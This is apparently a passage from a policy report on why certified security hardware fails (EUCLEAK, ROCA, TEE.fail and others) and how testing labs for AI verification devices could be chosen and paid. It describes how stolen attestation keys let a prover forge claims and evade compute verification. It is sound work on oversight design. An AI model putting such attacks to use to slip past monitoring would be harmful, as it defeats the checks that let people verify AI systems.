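The second flaw is in the part of Infineon's library that signs messages. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) found that the time the chip took to do one calculation depended on a secret number. With the right equipment, an attacker who had the device for a few minutes could obtain its signing key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a popular hardware key for logging in to websites, and found strong evidence that other Infineon security chips shared the flaw. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations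 that included the strictest grades of vulnerability analysis.

If each of those evaluations had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would be below 2 per cent. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower or, more plausibly, the evaluations weren't independent. Laboratories often reuse earlier results when a library has hardly changed, so the 80 certificates may represent only a few serious examinations of the flawed code. A verifier shouldn't count each certificate as a separate attempt to break the product.

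Roche's work stretched over two years with long pauses, and Roche abandoned it in summer 2023 before resuming in early 2024. An evaluator with a fixed budget would probably have stopped for good.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version 17 days after Roche's report. Owners of older keys can't update them. Infineon strengthened its library, and BSI issued three new certificates for TPMs (chips that store a computer's keys) with repaired software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Most of the affected security chips already in use can't be repaired.

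Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip to examine. Roche declined, reasoning that an accredited laboratory would have the source code and could check the repair better. Roche evidently thinks evaluation is worth having, even though 80 evaluations had missed the flaw Roche found. Roche also advised people to keep using the affected products, because a login key with this flaw is still much safer than no login key.

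### TPM-Fail, Minerva and the Titan key

A TPM also helps a computer show which software it started, which is the basis of one form of attestation. In 2019 researchers reported TPM-Fail, a flaw in an STMicroelectronics TPM. The chip had a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a 2018 French Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. As with EUCLEAK, the time the chip took to sign a message revealed information about its key. The researchers named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues later found six certificates that matched the vulnerable versions, so some buyers may have wrongly concluded that their chips were safe.

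Minerva, reported the same year, affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which was certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. The card's Common Criteria certificate was from 2012, and the flaw came from a cryptographic library with its own certificate from 2009. The library's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against this kind of leak. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake.

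The library's certificate was accurate, since its security target described the difference. The failure happened when another company built a product on the library. An evaluation that reuses a certified component is supposed to confirm that the new product uses it correctly, so on this account the laboratory that tested the card missed a documented hazard.

The Titan key was Google's hardware key for logging in. In 2021 Roche and others at the security firm NinjaLab showed that someone who had the key for about ten hours could copy its secret. Its chip came from an NXP family last certified under Common Criteria in 2015, according to Roche's conference slides. Janovsky and colleagues linked the flaw directly to seven certificates and then found 15 more that referred to the vulnerable library. Those 15 were mostly for electronic passports, though nobody has confirmed that those passports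 can be attacked.

In EUCLEAK, TPM-Fail, Minerva and Titan, a chip reveals its signing key through timing or faint electromagnetic signals. Engineers have known about this type of leak since the 1990s, and smartcard laboratories test for it, though these particular flaws were new to the public. These leaks matter for AI verification because a network tap, a power meter and an attesting chip all need to sign their records.

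### A card terminal and three kinds of FIPS failure

Simple attacks, as well as brilliant research, can defeat a certified product. Patel recounts how researchers got past the protection of a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal on which shoppers type their card's secret code, with little more than a paperclip. In Patel's view, the evaluators failed because nobody had imagined an attack with such cheap tools.

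FIPS 140 has certified products with badly flawed configurations for generating random numbers, on which every secret key depends. Cohney, Green and Heninger reported these flaws in 2018. Janovsky and colleagues note that the three found them by reading the public policy documents that accompany FIPS certificates. The scheme had therefore accepted documents that contained the information needed to spot the flaws.

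In 2013, Daniel Bernstein and others showed that some of Taiwan's citizen identity cards had produced predictable keys, although the cards' suppliers advertised FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certification. Nemec and colleagues attribute this to a manufacturing defect in part of the production. A factory can still ship defective units after a laboratory has approved a sound design and tested good samples.

In January 2010 the German firm SySS reported a way to bypass the protection on several encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that held FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. The encryption worked as certified. The flaw was in the password-checking program, which ran on the user's computer, outside the certified module. NIST also concluded that the fault lay there. Kingston recalled its drives, while the other two companies issued software updates. Certification of the module therefore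 did not ensure that the drive would keep a thief out.

### Attacks on the hardware behind AI attestation

AI attestation depends on trusted execution environments, and researchers have broken several of them since 2025. Three of the attacks were presented at the same leading security conference, BadRAM in 2025 and Battering RAM and TEE.fail in 2026 (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026, bibliography). TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced in October 2025, has the most direct consequences for AI verification.

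The TEE.fail researchers used cheap electronics and physical access to a server to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases, they said, these included attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that a remote verifier would accept as genuine.

The researchers also defeated the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, according to SecurityWeek, because an Nvidia GPU in a confidential computing system relies on the protected environment of the Intel or AMD processor next to it. They could then run AI workloads without the protection that the attestation was supposed to confirm.

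The H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate doesn't address TEE.fail. It covers the cryptographic module in the GPU, while TEE.fail took its keys from another company's processor. The certificate is therefore consistent with the attack, even though Nvidia probably obtained it months after TEE.fail became public.

Intel and AMD replied that their protection does not cover attacks requiring physical access, and SC Media reports that neither plans to fix the weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that a fix would require changing the memory encryption hardware inside the processor, and that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack. The weakness therefore comes partly from a design choice.

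The companies' reply is reasonable for their usual customers. A bank that rents a cloud server worries mainly about other tenants, malicious software and dishonest employees. Cloud providers guard their data centres closely, and *TEE Anchor* gives this as a reason why machines there are harder to attack physically.

In AI verification, the prover employs the guards who control physical access to the servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, but a prover that owns the server already has that. The access the attack requires is unlikely in an ordinary cloud but normal in a verified data centre. A protection profile that named the data centre's owner as the attacker would probably exclude every Intel and AMD server processor that TEE.fail affects, unless the verifier added a tamper-resistant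 enclosure.

Excluding physical attacks solves only part of the problem. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The attack extracts the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A machine could then appear up to date without being secure.

### Why the evaluators missed these flaws

Four common explanations cover most, but not all, cases in which a certified product is later broken. The flaw may have been outside the evaluation's boundary, the evaluators may have assumed too weak an attacker, the product may have inherited the flaw from a component, or the attack may have been new.

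| Case | Main cause | Could an evaluation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | New discovery, spread by an inherited library | Perhaps, since the pattern was visible in the keys |
| EUCLEAK | Missed leak of a known type, spread by an inherited library | Yes in principle, since laboratories had the source code |
| TPM-Fail | Missed leak of a known type | Yes |
| Minerva | Inherited library, probably used wrongly | Yes, since the library's security target gave a warning |
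| Titan key | Inherited library with a leak of a known type | Perhaps, with enough time and equipment |
| PIN-entry device | Nobody tried a cheap attack | Yes |
| Taiwanese identity cards | Manufacturing defect | Only by sampling finished cards |
| Encrypted USB drives | Outside the boundary | Only with a wider boundary |
| TEE.fail | Attacker excluded by the makers | Yes, if someone had required protection from the owner |

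Only ROCA has a good claim to be a new discovery, and even there the evidence was in the chips' output. Several of the others were misses. The component was inside the boundary, the evaluators were supposed to assume a capable attacker, and the leak was of a known type. Evaluators with more time or better skills, or a second group of evaluators, might have found it. This should encourage anyone designing tests for AI verification tools, because it is easier to reduce misses than to anticipate new kinds of flaws.

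Makers have some control over which parts of a product count as evaluated, even after a flaw appears. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 official updates to certificates for products with known flaws. Several dismissed the flaws as outside the evaluated part of the product and left the reasoning in a confidential report. *Chain of trust*, by Janovsky and colleagues, describes makers who narrowed the scope of certification after a flaw was found instead of repairing the product. It also cites a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that its network was safe. The certification report stated that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network".

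One flaw can do widespread damage because certified products can inherit it from the components they rely on. In *Chain of trust*, the certified component with the widest reach was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other certified products relied on that chip directly or indirectly. By November 2023, 23 per cent of all valid smartcard certificates depended on ten components. Components with a wide reach also tended to have higher assurance levels, as one would expect, since developers prefer to build on well-tested ones.

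Verification systems could easily repeat this pattern. If a tap, a power meter and an attesting chip all sign their records with the same model of security chip, a single flaw like EUCLEAK could defeat all three. Certifying each device separately would not reveal the shared dependency, so someone has to check the whole system for it.

### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

The broken products show where certification ultimately failed. Patel's nine classes describe failures in the evaluations themselves, and would apply to a network tap roughly as follows.

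| Class | What goes wrong | How it might affect a tap |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The boundary is too wide, too narrow or full of assumptions | The evaluation leaves out the clock |
| Conformance | The product lacks something its protection profile requires | The tap cannot store its own log |
| Coverage of requirements | The product behaves differently from the written claim | The tap accepts an update it should refuse |
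| Evidence | The documents don't connect the results to an exact version | Nobody can show which firmware the laboratory tested |
| Cryptography | The maker vouches for parts that other companies built | A supplier won't explain its source of random numbers |
| Coverage of testing | Evaluators test the easy parts most thoroughly | They test normal traffic but can't trigger a hardware fault |
| Vulnerability analysis | Limits on time and on the assumed attacker keep the search shallow | Evaluators assume a basic attacker when the owner is a government |
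| Guidance | The manual doesn't lead to the tested configuration | Installers follow a different manual |
| Later drift | The product or its settings change after certification | A patch replaces the certified firmware |

Some of these failures mostly cost money. If a tap lacks a required feature or contradicts its security target, the evaluators will usually notice and withhold the certificate until the maker fixes it. The dangerous failures leave a valid certificate in place, particularly failures in scoping, test coverage, vulnerability analysis and guidance, and later drift.

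Patel's account of testing explains how a product can pass every test and still have a large gap. Evaluators can easily test how a device answers a connection, because they control the machine on the other end. It's harder to test how the device behaves when it starts the connection. Some requirements concern what happens when a part fails, and if nothing outside the device can cause the failure, the maker has to supply a special version for the test. The evaluators then approve behaviour they have seen only in a modified product. The certificate doesn't show which requirements they tested thoroughly and which they barely tested.

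Recording a correct refusal is difficult too. Evaluators can capture the successful connection when a device accepts a valid login, but when it refuses a bad one over an encrypted link, they may see only that the connection closed and have to infer why. Patel recommends that products report why they refused. A tap has to refuse many things that a prover might send it, and this reporting is easy to add at the design stage.

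The study draws on only one evaluator's experience at one laboratory, mostly with network and server products. Public documents back the nine classes, but the study does not measure how often any of them occurs. Patel also admits to having the least direct experience of vulnerability analysis, the class that matters most for ROCA and EUCLEAK. The taxonomy is a good checklist for a team designing a tap or writing its protection profile, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely a certified tap is to fail.

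### Did anyone promise more?

Defenders of certification can reply that a certified product was only supposed to meet its security target, not to be unbreakable. Patel agrees and thinks many of the failures look predictable given that limit. In the case of the USB drives, this reply fully defends the laboratory, which examined the module it was asked to examine.

The laboratories were supposed to test for flaws like EUCLEAK and ROCA, and they wrongly concluded that the affected chips were secure. The strictest evaluations were meant to establish that the chips could resist an attacker with high attack potential and physical access to the device. Roche was such an attacker, and his EUCLEAK attack succeeded. ROCA also affected chips certified at high assurance levels, and exploiting it didn't even require physical access.

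Even where the defence works and the laboratory is blameless, it gives little comfort to a verifier, who still can't rely on the product.

A second, stronger defence of certification is that the public sees only the flaws that got through. When evaluators find a flaw before certification, the maker repairs it and the laboratory's report stays confidential. Suppose one product arrives at the laboratory with 40 flaws and leaves with four, while another has four from the start and is never evaluated. A researcher who studied the finished products would find them equally safe and conclude that certification had made no difference, although it had removed 90 per cent of the first product's flaws.

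Evaluators do catch some mistakes. Patel describes devices that accept outdated versions of a protocol or fail to reject an invalid digital certificate, and makers sometimes have to issue new firmware before they can pass. The defence is plausible, but nobody has published a count of how many such mistakes would have let an attacker in, rather than only contradicting a document, and there is currently no good way to tell whether the number is large or small.

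### A comparison that would settle the matter

The most direct test would compare each product before and after its evaluation. The maker would keep a copy of the version it first submitted. Once the laboratory had certified the final version, an independent red team would attack both for the same number of hours without knowing which was which. If the team found 12 serious flaws in the first version and four in the second, much of the improvement would be due to the evaluation. If it found 12 and 11, the evaluation would have done little to remove serious flaws.

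A third version would show whether the money could have been better spent. If an evaluation costs $300,000 and attackers charge $150 an hour, the same money would pay for 2,000 hours of attacks. To produce the third version, one red team could spend those hours finding flaws in the original, and the maker would repair them. A second team would then attack all three versions. Here too, the organisers should judge each flaw by whether it would let a prover make a false claim or let a verifier see something secret.

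Testing one product would prove very little, because its maker or laboratory might be unusually good. Testing ten products at several laboratories would be far more informative. The organisers could also plant flaws modelled on the old cases, such as a signing chip that leaks its key or a library with an unsafe fast mode, and a laboratory that missed those could not claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

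Flaws like ROCA would remain a problem, because the evaluators and the red team may not yet know how to look for them. The best that organisers can do is keep every version and have a new team attack it a few years later with better methods. Makers of established products may have discarded the versions they first submitted or refuse to hand them over. Hardly anyone has yet submitted an AI verification tool for evaluation, so governments and funders can still require makers to keep the first version.

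## Who chooses and pays the testers

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the maker of a product picks the laboratory, pays it and can take the next product to another laboratory. Chipmakers therefore paid the laboratories that missed the EUCLEAK and TPM-Fail vulnerabilities. Nobody has shown that the money affected those verdicts, and evaluators with no stake in the outcome miss flaws too. But a laboratory that searches harder than its rivals may lose work, and this incentive is the most familiar form of evaluator capture.

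A laboratory can be captured by its clients without anyone taking a bribe or even making a false statement. Suppose an evaluator has spent two days on a component that looks slightly odd. The evaluator can honestly either spend a third day on it or report that the search found nothing, and a client waiting to sell the product would prefer the report. A laboratory that usually stops after two days will finish sooner, charge less and attract more clients.

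### The case against vendor-paid laboratories

Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* starts from the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. A town has 100 cars for sale, half worth $2,000 and half worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers won't pay more than the average value of $1,500, so owners of good cars keep them, and the price falls towards $1,000. Certificates could prevent this by identifying the good cars, but only if certifying a good car costs less than certifying a bad one. When testing laboratories compete to be lenient, that difference in cost disappears.

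Certification can attract dishonest customers. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman of websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, an industry endorsement scheme. Those sites were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites picked at random, presumably because a dishonest operator could buy the seal for less than it would cost to clean up the site.

In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Bond and Anderson trace the problem to a change in who does the testing. In 1970 a US defence task force under Willis Ware recommended that experts working for the authority responsible for a computer system inspect it. The National Security Agency later did these inspections under the Orange Book, an American forerunner of Common Criteria. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, commercial laboratories do the work instead, and a vendor will naturally prefer a laboratory that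 asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

Governments had good reasons to move testing to private laboratories, which promised more evaluated products at lower cost. According to Anderson and Fuloria, a vendor needed a government sponsor to get into the earlier Orange Book process, which then often took two or three years, so certified products were well behind the rest of the market. Those delays would probably return if a government agency had to test every AI verification tool.

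The vendor also influences what the laboratory examines, and even a completely independent laboratory can't correct for that. American standards for high-security locks required them to resist picking for a set time but ignored other known ways of opening them. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that the manufacturers had in effect written the standards around threats they could handle easily. Patel blames badly drawn boundaries in Common Criteria evaluations on marketing pressure or on consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate.

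### Can public authorities keep laboratories honest?

Defenders of the system reply that the government body reviewing each report can also withdraw the laboratory's licence. A laboratory that lost its licence would lose all its clients, and that risk should outweigh the wish to please one of them. The review also seems to be more than a formality, since many of the FIPS reviewers' comments remain unsettled.

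But the reviewers mostly see a report. They can notice if a prescribed test is missing, but they can't easily tell if a good attacker would have kept looking for another month. The threat to withdraw licences has also lacked credibility. In 2009 Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, even when flaws later turned up in products it had passed. Three years later Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none, and they reported that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that the authorities should punish a laboratory from time to time to deter the others.

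A dispute over digital tachographs helps to explain why authorities are reluctant to act against the laboratories they license. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for the devices were insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could then challenge the evaluation and damage confidence in its own licensed laboratories, or accept the French design at some cost to road safety, and it accepted the design. An authority that licenses laboratories has a reputation to protect, and withdrawing a licence amounts to admitting that earlier certificates may be worthless.

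A sponsor can also choose a laboratory that is unlikely to ask hard questions. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the promoters of Iceland's planned national medical database picked a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate its security target. That document covered passwords and audit records in the standard way but left out the harder problem of stopping people from working out private facts by combining permitted queries.

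Murdoch and colleagues found that no government body had certified the PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip, although Patel calls it certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a British banking association, which described such devices as "Common Criteria evaluated". The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the work, and their request for the report was refused. The authority could hardly discipline a laboratory that nobody would name. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the scheme, showed little interest in protecting the Common Criteria name. A government that asks for "evaluated" network taps could likewise end up with devices that no government body has certified.

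Voting machine makers in the United States also pay the laboratories that test their machines, but the government has been tougher on these laboratories. In 2006 the Election Assistance Commission refused interim accreditation to Ciber, which had already tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, because the company could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. The public learned of this only in January 2007, after the midterm elections, when The New York Times reported it. In October 2008 the Commission suspended another laboratory, SysTest, and reinstated it the following year.

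### What a laboratory loses by failing a client

A worked example shows how strong the threat of losing a licence would have to be. All its figures are assumptions. A laboratory makes a profit of $60,000 on each evaluation, and one client will have four more products to certify over the next few years. The client will bring each of them back with 90 per cent probability if the current product passes, but only 20 per cent if it fails. Failing the product therefore costs the laboratory

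(0.9 − 0.2) × 4 × $60,000 = $168,000

in expected profit. Suppose also that finding the flaw that would make the product fail takes another 200 hours of work, at a cost of $30,000. Finally, suppose the laboratory's accreditation is worth $6 million in future profit.

| | Client chooses the laboratory | A neutral body assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit lost by failing the product | $168,000 | $0 |
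| Cost of the extra search | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total gain from a careless pass | $198,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of losing accreditation that would cancel the gain | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Assigning laboratories, instead of letting vendors choose them, removes most of the temptation to give a favorable verdict, because a laboratory's next job no longer depends on what it finds. But assignment doesn't make the laboratory work harder. If the fee is fixed and the laboratory believes that no one ever loses accreditation, it profits by skipping hours of testing under either arrangement, so somebody also has to check its work.

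### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

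The old system had the kinds of safeguards that defenders of certification rely on. Auditors needed a licence, which the regulator renewed every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

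The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old arrangement. The researchers changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
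- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the same colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of airborne particle readings at these plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

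Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due only to better auditors joining the reformed scheme.

Factories responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

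The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, though that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A reputation for leniency stays valuable if plants can still choose their auditors, even when someone re-measures a fifth of the readings. Without re-measurement, auditors can pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

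Some false reporting continued, and two years may be too short to tell whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator nevertheless approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. The scheme is evidently practical enough for a government to run, but its adoption does not show that the 80 per cent reduction lasted.

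Anderson and Fuloria thought regulating certifiers was "very likely to be a bad idea" and wanted the owners of industrial plants, who bear the losses when a control system fails, to drive certification. (Fuloria's research had funding from ABB, which sells such systems.) Gujarat's old safeguards support their pessimism about licensing. But Gujarat's reforms worked by changing who chose and paid the auditors, whereas Common Criteria authorities have mostly left vendors to choose and pay their testers.

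### How far the result carries over to security testing

Part of a security evaluation closely resembles an emissions test. If a laboratory reports that a tap recorded all traffic up to a certain rate, a second laboratory can send the same traffic through an identical tap and compare the results. Random re-checks of such measurements should work about as well as re-checks of emissions tests did in Gujarat.

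Searching for unknown flaws is different because nobody knows the right answer. When a second team finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been careless or unlucky. Suppose that a careful laboratory misses a difficult flaw 40 per cent of the time and a careless one 90 per cent. A single miss is only 2.25 times as likely from the careless laboratory as from the careful one, which is too little evidence to withdraw a licence. Five independent misses out of five would be about 58 times as likely. But at Gujarat's rate, a laboratory that does 20 evaluations a year would face only four re-checks, and many of those would find no flaw, so an authority could take several years to identify a bad laboratory.

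An authority could judge laboratories more quickly by sending each one a few samples with planted flaws among its ordinary work and counting how many of the flaws it reports. A laboratory that expects such samples has a reason to test every product thoroughly. But the samples would have to look like genuine submissions, so product makers would need to cooperate and keep the planted flaws secret.

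Paying laboratories for accuracy is harder to copy. A bonus for every flaw reported would encourage laboratories to submit trivial ones, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would penalise a laboratory that found something the second team missed. It seems safer to pay a bonus for finding planted flaws. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI, has proposed restricting such payments. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. That rule sensibly forbids a bonus for passing a product, but read literally it would also forbid bug bounties. A rule for hardware should distinguish between paying for a particular verdict and paying for thoroughness.

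Assignments would also have to last longer, because a laboratory may need months to learn how a complicated device works, whereas an auditor can measure a chimney's emissions in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. A laboratory could keep testing the same tap through its first evaluation and one major revision, and a new draw would then bring in new attackers.

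### An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed something close to the Gujarat model for AI. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, they object that claims about the safety of AI systems still depend on tests by the developer or a company the developer selects. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits.

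The memo recommends that Congress act. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that the agencies' own neutral technical oversight will erode as a result. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure as the agencies. Assigning audits by lottery would help, because officials would have little discretion over which firm gets which audit, though they could still influence the outcome through the list of accredited firms.

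The proposal concerns audits of AI models and would need to change for verification hardware. An AI model has one developer, who might pay the fee, but a network tap involves a maker, a prover and a verifier, who want different things from the test. Under Anderson and Fuloria's principle that whoever bears the loss should drive certification, the prover and the verifier should both have a say in choosing the laboratory. Each could strike a few laboratories from the list before the draw, as lawyers do with jurors.

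An American clearinghouse would not look neutral to China. For equipment that both countries rely on, each could keep its own list of laboratories, and an agreed random draw could select one laboratory from each list. This would cost about twice as much as a single evaluation, but each report would also provide a check on the other.

Opt-in fees would be a bigger weakness for hardware than for models. Companies that can stop contributing when they dislike the results can pressure the whole pool, much as a single vendor can pressure a laboratory. Edelman's websites also show the risk of voluntary schemes with a weak test. A government could avoid both problems by making certification a condition of an export licence and collecting the fee with the application.

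AI companies are meanwhile hiring auditors under looser rules. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December as part of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors first. The commitment covers how companies manage AI, not verification devices, but it may establish habits that device makers will copy.

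Some auditors are uneasy about the arrangement. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the Accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Both work for firms that sell audits and might gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. Still, careful security laboratories described the same worry to Murdoch and colleagues.

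Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Five ways to pay for tests

| Source of money | Who can dismiss the tester | Who sets the scope | Whether the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
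| Vendor's fee | The vendor, by going elsewhere next time | Mostly the vendor, unless a protection profile is compulsory | As long as buyers demand certificates |
| Pooled levy | The body that runs the pool | That body, or a public protection profile | Yes if the levy is compulsory, perhaps not if companies can opt out |
| Government budget | The agency or the legislature | The agency | Until priorities change |
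| Philanthropy | The donor, by not renewing the grant | The donor and the tester together | Usually for the length of a grant |
| Prizes | Nobody, because entrants choose themselves | Whoever writes the contest rules | Until the prize is won or withdrawn |

A compulsory levy with randomly assigned testers looks best for routine certification, since neither the vendor nor any other single company can dismiss the tester. Competing companies may face antitrust problems if they manage the fund themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore recommends an independent non-profit manager, advised by industry and civil society, and published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. The plan concerns AI models, but its criteria, such as a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, would also suit hardware testers.

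Government money is better for starting the work, because verification tools still have few buyers who could pay a levy. IFP thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone, and wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund the research. But with government funding, one agency may end up writing the requirements, testing against them and judging the results.

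One remedy is to put a separate body between the maker and the agency that decides. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess AI models. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They also have secure facilities, which a hardware red team would need. A foreign government, however, would have no more reason to trust the centres than to trust the agencies that sponsor them.

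Philanthropy can move quickly and pay for work that no company or agency wants, but donors may have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. Its follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects that the Forum's independence guidelines let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such ties don't prove that any evaluation was biased. But a donor who owned shares in a chipmaker could gain or lose a great deal from a test of that company's attestation, and readers of the results should know about those shares.

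Prizes avoid the problem of dismissal, because an entrant who embarrasses the organiser can still claim the money. US law makes them fairly easy to set up. IFP notes that federal agencies may create prize competitions under a 2010 act and let private non-profits run them or supply the rewards. The weakness of prizes, as with bounties, is that they pay only for success.

### The cost of test hardware

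Testing AI verification tools can cost far more than testing a smartcard because the equipment around the tool is so expensive. Suppose a red team works 4,000 hours at $150 an hour, for a labour cost of $600,000. Adding one server at an assumed $300,000 brings the total to $900,000, a third of which is hardware. If the test instead needs a full rack, which IFP prices at over $3 million, the total exceeds $3.6 million, and hardware makes up at least 83 per cent of it.

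Most laboratories could not buy a rack for a single client and would have to borrow one, which would give the lender influence over the test. A chipmaker or cloud company that lends a rack can ask for it back, delay delivery or forbid attacks that might damage it. IFP's proposed testbeds would also rely on donated equipment, and they would be safer from this influence if donors gave up ownership. Sharing a rack among many tests would also make the cost manageable, since a $3 million rack used for 30 tests would add only $100,000 to the cost of each, provided that none of them destroyed it.

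A levy on chip exports could pay for even the expensive version of testing. Ten tests a year at $3.6 million each would cost $36 million. If a million chips a year needed export licences, the levy would be $36 a chip, or about 0.1 per cent of the price of a $30,000 processor. These figures are assumptions too, but they would have to be far off for the levy to seriously burden exporters. The same $36 million would take up a large share of a public agency's budget. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work.

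Not every test needs a rack. A laboratory can attack a tap's housing, signing key and update mechanism on a bench, and can ruin several samples at little cost. It needs the expensive machines to test attestation from the AI chips themselves, or to find out whether a combination of tools can distinguish real training from real inference.

Someone also has to pay for checks after installation. Murdoch and colleagues note that the Ware Report separated certifying a design from certifying each installation, and they regret that the payments industry takes much less care over installations. A vendor's fee normally covers only the design evaluation. Inspectors check a data centre's cables on the prover's premises. If the prover also chooses and pays them, independent testing of the tap's design will not make up for their lack of independence. The pool that pays for evaluations should also pay for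 these inspections.

### A small pool of experts

Random assignment requires a reasonably large pool of testers. The field has barely 50 people, and those who understand the tools well enough to break them are often the ones building them. Suppose 25 of the 50 work for companies with a product to sell, and another ten have recently advised such a company. The remaining 15 could form two teams of six, so a client would have a 50% chance of guessing which team would test its product. Lucid's testbed keeps builders and attackers separate for one project, but an industry can't do this with so few people.

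Specialists from neighbouring fields, such as smartcard evaluators and the academics who broke Intel, AMD and Infineon products, could enlarge the pool of testers. A team might have five of these specialists and one verification expert, who would explain what a false claim looks like but take no part in the verdict. Rival makers could also test each other's products. They would have a strong incentive to find flaws and an almost as strong incentive to exaggerate them, so a neutral laboratory would have to reproduce every finding.

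The conflicts of interest that matter may involve work an evaluator hopes to get in the future. Bak-Coleman complains that the Forum's guidelines overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't prevent an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Hardware testers are somewhat less likely to lose access, because anyone can buy a device on open sale, as the people who broke security chips often did. But they would still need the maker's goodwill to see the source code.

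Job offers are the harder problem, since a well-funded startup can hire the person testing its product. A clearinghouse could bar testers from working for the maker for a year after the verdict, but the field has so few employers that testers would expect higher pay in return.

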